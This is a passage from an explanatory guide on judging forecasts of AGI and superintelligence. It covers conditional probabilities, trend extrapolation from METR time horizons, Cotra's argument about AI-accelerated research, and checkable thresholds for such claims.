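The formula is easy to apply to the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI date. If the panel doesn't agree before 2100 that AGI exists, it can't have agreed by any earlier year, so the second half of the formula is zero. With an 80% chance that the panel agrees before 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The median expert's conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

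The condition on the AGI date also applies to the ASI date derived from it. Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive exactly ten years after AGI, the panel's figures would support only a 40% chance of it by 2060, not the 50% that someone might announce after adding ten years to 2050.

However, both 80% and 2050 are medians of many people's answers, and the panelist in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three panelists answer like this:

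| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | If so, by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 19% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, about twice the true median of 19%. The error may be much smaller for the real panel's answers, but the institute would have to multiply each person's own answers and then take the median to find out.

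A forecast that assumes "no deliberate slowdown" is harder to convert into an unconditional one, because AGI could still arrive during a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by some year without a slowdown and 10% with one. If a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Few forecasters publish both the chance of a slowdown and the chance of AGI if one happens, so readers usually can't do this calculation.

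Some forecasters haven't been clear about the condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts assume AI progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". It admitted that its earlier supplementary material had implied the dates already allowed for slowdowns, while some of the authors had assumed they did not. Its older and newer dates are therefore not strictly comparable, and some of the difference could come from the change in assumptions.

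If a forecast assumes no slowdown, that assumption has to hold for longer for ASI than for AGI. If there is an 85% chance of no slowdown before AGI and a 70% chance of none between AGI and ASI, the chance of reaching ASI without one is about 60%. A slowdown may well be more likely after AGI than before it, because AGI would give governments a much more obvious reason to step in. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* puts superintelligence less than a year after AGI unless humanity chooses to go slower. That estimate could be right about the technology and still give a date that is years too early if people do slow down.

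## How can a measured trend be told apart from a speculative claim about superintelligence?

A forecast of superintelligence can start from good data and still be mostly guesswork. Current measurements, such as time horizons, cover AI near or below the level of skilled people. Predicting a date for AI far above that level requires further assumptions, and each one without evidence makes the forecast more speculative.

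### Seven questions to ask

1. Could a judge decide whether the prediction had come true? In 2025 Sam Altman said that AGI would "probably get developed" before the end of President Trump's term, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The same year he called AGI "not a super-useful term", as the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood records. Without a definition, nobody will be able to tell in January 2029 whether Altman was right.
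2. Does anyone measure the quantity now? METR measures the length of task that AI can finish. Nobody measures how far AI is from the best people across all fields.
3. Is the date a modest extension of the data?
4. What else has to be true, and is there evidence for each part?
5. Can outsiders see that evidence?
6. What result would count against the claim? A statement that something "may" happen is compatible with every outcome.
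7. What does the speaker gain if people believe it? An early date can bring investors to an AI company and donations to a group that warns about AI. A late date can help someone who sells an alternative. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to check the evidence more carefully.

Comparing the length of an extrapolation with the range of the data helps show whether it is modest, though there is no exact cutoff. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 16 hours in spring 2026, or nearly 15 doublings. Reaching two working weeks (80 hours) would take 2.3 more doublings, about a sixth of the range already covered. The same number of doublings again would give tasks that take one person about 230 years. Both figures come from extending the same trend, but only the two-week figure is close enough to the data to deserve much trust.

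### Four kinds of claim

The answers sort most claims into four kinds:

- A measurement gives a quantity that somebody has observed.
- An extrapolation extends measurements and assumes that the trend continues.
- A model result comes from equations, some of whose inputs nobody has measured well.
- An assertion gives a date without explaining how the speaker reached it.

One argument can contain several kinds. Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, argued from METR's study of Anthropic to superintelligence within a year. She had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

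1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.
2. Some of that progress comes from bigger training runs, whose growth hasn't sped up. Better algorithms must therefore account for the whole increase, so they must be arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
3. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, a given speedup in algorithms takes the square of that speedup in labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra squares a range of 2 to 3 and gets 4 to 9.
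4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speedup in labour may need to be about 10.
5. Better AI will speed up researchers further. If this compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

The arithmetic in step 2 is easy to check. If better algorithms used to supply a share $w$ of all progress, doubling the total without any help from training compute means speeding up algorithms by a factor of

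$$\frac{1+w}{w}=1+\frac{1}{w}$$

This gives 3 if the share was a half and 2.5 if it was two-thirds.

Only step 1 is close to a measurement, and even that includes METR's subjective guess about how much AI contributed. Step 3 assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, whereas Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were about 2.6 and close to zero. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing power for *experiments* probably drove some of it. If so, AI has raised researchers' productivity by less than Cotra's figure of 10 implies.

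Step 5 is the most speculative because it extends from AI research to every other field. Many people who forecast a late arrival of superintelligence accept that AI will automate AI research, but expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back afterwards. Tadepalli points out that METR's study at Anthropic has no bearing on this step, so its findings should not change these forecasters' minds about the shortage.

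Cotra's argument still does well on several of the questions. She publishes her assumptions, says her figure of 10 is very uncertain, and calls the final extrapolation naive. A critic can reject one step and work out how that affects the rest of the argument.

### Dates from AI companies and forecasters

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that in 2027 AI could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend holds. This claim is an extrapolation and is much closer to the data. Counting from May 2026, AI would reach a 50% success rate on two-week tasks in February 2027 if horizons double every four months, and in September 2027 if they double every seven. For an 80% success rate, the dates are about December 2027 and early 2029, so anyone checking the claim needs to choose a success rate first. The claim isn't about superintelligence, since people already do tasks that take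 weeks.

OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher is a target, not a forecast. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" toward a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028. A company can set a target without expecting to meet it, so a miss would be little evidence about OpenAI's judgment. The wording is also loose enough that some might argue today's models already qualify. OpenAI could turn the target into a forecast by giving a probability of success and a test that someone outside the company would judge.

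Model results need more care because they often depend on a condition that people leave out. Tom Davidson's toy model, which Lifland and colleagues cite, puts superintelligence about a year after November 2026, but only if software improvements alone cause an intelligence explosion. The compute-centric model in the previous section also gives about a year, but measured from the arrival of AGI, so the two results agree much less than they seem to. If AGI arrived in 2035, the compute-centric model would put superintelligence in 2036.

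The dates that forecasting models produce can also change a lot in a short time. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that his personal guess was "about 50% chance by end of 2028" for automating the whole AI research process (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Six weeks later, he and his colleagues thought the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. New evidence can justify such a change, but anyone quoting one of these dates should say which version of the forecast it came from.

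In September 2024, Altman asserted that superintelligence might be a "few thousand days" away, but he named no measure that could be checked before that time had passed. Two thousand days would end in March 2030, three thousand in December 2032 and five thousand in June 2038. Lockwood reads the phrase as the shorter end of a decade, but reading it as five thousand days isn't clearly wrong. Altman also gains if investors believe him, because he heads a company that raises billions to build such systems.

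### Tracing a headline

On November 19, 2026, the news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a headline that continued: "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". Three forecasts from the previous two weeks could support that wording, but each is narrower than the headline:

- Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Under their project's definitions, TED-AI comes before superintelligence.
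- Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year", with the condition "if we do not slow". He said this in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*.
- Cotra's date holds only if the acceleration compounds.

The meaning of "superintelligence" also differs between these sources. Christiano means AI that is much better than humans at almost everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also uses the word for SAR, which only has to be superhuman at AI research. The three sources are not independent confirmations, because all of them respond to METR's study, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's draft.

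Other people who take the risk seriously are more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of the AI safety community still expects the most extreme risks to be a few years away.

Christiano's estimate of one-third is the easiest of the three to score. It falls somewhere between a model result and an assertion, because he didn't derive it from a published calculation but did set out his evidence at length in lectures that month (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself, and he called for AI companies to pause work on better algorithms, which wouldn't obviously help OpenAI.

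Suppose November 2027 passes without superintelligence and without a slowdown by AI companies. Christiano gave that outcome about a 67% chance, while someone who gave superintelligence a 1% chance would have given it 99%. The result would favour the sceptic by only 1.5 to 1. If superintelligence does arrive, the result would favour Christiano by 33 to 1. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #194* that some people will call the forecasters discredited if 2027 turns out to be ordinary, but the forecasters should lose only a little credibility. If AI companies do slow down, the forecast no longer applies, and the outcome would be little evidence for either side.

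### Do sceptical claims do any better?

Gizmodo's headline, that the average expert disagrees with Big Tech about superintelligence, has as many problems as Defense One's. The article gives rapid progress "only a 23% chance", repeating the misreading that the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected. It also treats Dario Amodei's prediction for 2026 or 2027 as a forecast of superintelligence, but Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", which could still be worse than the best humans.

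Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. He gives no date by which the claim could be checked. A language model that met a demanding definition of AGI would be evidence against his claim, but his defenders could reply that it was no longer just a language model. Today's leading systems already use outside tools and learn by trial and error after being trained on text. To make the claim testable, LeCun would have to say which of these additions count as a different path. He also has a stake in being right, since he founded a company to develop another kind of AI.

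Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an earlier interview that AGI was about a decade away. He based this estimate on experience rather than calculation. It is more useful than LeCun's claim because it gives a date, so the arrival of AGI in 2028 would show that it was much too late. But Karpathy had no more data about the last steps to AGI than the people who expect it sooner, so his estimate is no better supported than a forecast of "next year", even though it sounds more careful.

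| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: tasks of several weeks in 2027 | Extrapolation | A 50% time horizon well below 80 hours at the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Target | Nothing, unless OpenAI adds a probability |
| Davidson's toy model: superintelligence in about a year | Model result | A software-driven explosion that takes several years |
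| Cotra: superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds | Extrapolation and model result | Progress still only twice the old rate in late 2027 |
| Altman: "a few thousand days" | Assertion | No superintelligence by about 2038 |
| Elon Musk, in late 2024: AI will "100%" exceed all humans combined by 2030 | Assertion | No such AI in 2030, if people can agree on what it would be |
| LeCun: language models are "not a viable path" | Assertion about a method | A language model that meets a definition of AGI |
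| Karpathy: AGI in about a decade | Judgment from experience | AGI several years before or after the mid-2030s |

### Is speculation reasonable when no data can exist?

Nobody can have data on superintelligence before it exists, so if we rejected every claim that lacks such data, we would never prepare for it. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, makes a version of this argument. ChatGPT-level AI seemed decades away in 2021 and arrived the next year. The page claims no special knowledge of when smarter-than-human AI will come and says it could take ten years, or a breakthrough could come tomorrow, but it still concludes that humanity should react soon.

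A government can reasonably prepare for a 10% risk without believing that superintelligence will arrive in a particular year. The risk isn't a reason to trust anyone who names a year, because a forecast made without data should cover a very wide range of dates.

A very wide forecast can still assign a substantial chance to superintelligence arriving soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once told Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superhuman AI, that it might plausibly take thousands of years to arrive. He described his uncertainty as being "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know how many zeros the number of years had. If the wait is between 1 and 10,000 years, and each factor of ten is equally likely, there is a 25% chance that it ends within ten years. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson now thinks he was wrong not to take the next decade more seriously, which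 his stated uncertainty had already given him a reason to do.

The 25% depends on an arbitrary choice of range. If the shortest possible wait is ten years, the chance is zero. A number produced this way can be a reason not to ignore a possibility, but it shouldn't be given as much weight as one based on measurements.

### Don't trends need an assumption too?

People who extrapolate from a trend assume that it will continue, but some people who follow trends expect a change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that the faster growth since 2024 will slow again in 2026 or 2027. AI companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising as fast once it is already large.

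The assumption behind a short extrapolation is easier to test, and an error in it usually changes the forecast less. If the doubling time is seven months instead of four, AI reaches two-week tasks seven months later than expected. If the return to AI research is a little lower than expected, an intelligence explosion might not happen at all. A nine-month extrapolation can also be checked after nine months, whereas a model of what AI will do after it automates research can't be tested until that happens.

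However, extrapolating a trend is less reliable if the trend's causes are about to change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its current rate. Or it could accelerate dramatically, for example if AI starts to speed up AI research. This range is so wide that almost no outcome could prove it wrong, so it is less useful as a forecast than as a list of causes to watch.

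### Observations that would change the classification

Anthropic has a threshold for one of these causes, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest it had sustained before AI contributed much. It told investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra believes it already has.

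Claims about superintelligence could have similar thresholds. The exact numbers below are judgment calls, but each would be hard to reach unless the claim it tests were at least partly right.

| Measure | Threshold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI helped | Twice as fast at three companies, with data that outsiders can check | About twice as fast at Anthropic, with most of the evidence redacted |
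| Time that algorithms take to double in efficiency while staff and chips stay level | Three doublings in a row, each at least 10% shorter than the last | Leading companies are still adding staff and chips |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | All of it for one full generation of models, with no loss of pace | 26% at Anthropic in August, under supervision |
| Remote freelance projects that AI completes successfully | 80%, without training on similar projects | Under 5% in April |
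| Unrelated fields in which AI beats the best people by twice their lead over the median professional | 18 out of 20 | Nobody runs such a test |

OpenAI's evidence on the first measure is less dramatic than METR's. Mother Jones reports that the company published richer data than METR could and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar metric. OpenAI's researchers still found AI very helpful, and many employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Either Anthropic is unusual or one of the measurements is misleading.

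A common yardstick would help to settle this. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, and has published its base models' perplexity over time. (A base model is one that has had only the first stage of training.) Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Nobody has to write an answer key, so the measure still works after AI reaches human level. But to compare their models, companies would have to use the same texts, keep them out of training and adjust for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. Perplexity also leaves out what a model learns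 after the first stage of training, and much of the recent progress has come from those later stages.

The thresholds for pace, doubling time and research leadership concern only AI research. If AI companies reached all three, an intelligence explosion in software would no longer be speculative, but a date for superintelligence still might be. The freelance projects test the link that Tadepalli thinks is missing, because they include many kinds of work that have little to do with AI research. If AI were still failing at most of the freelance projects a year after it began running its own research, that would be strong evidence for a long interval between AGI and ASI.

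Only the 20-field test would measure superintelligence itself. It needs a scale of ability for each field, and most fields still lack one. Somebody would have to build the missing scales before AI got good at the work in those fields, because afterwards it would be hard to find people qualified to check them.
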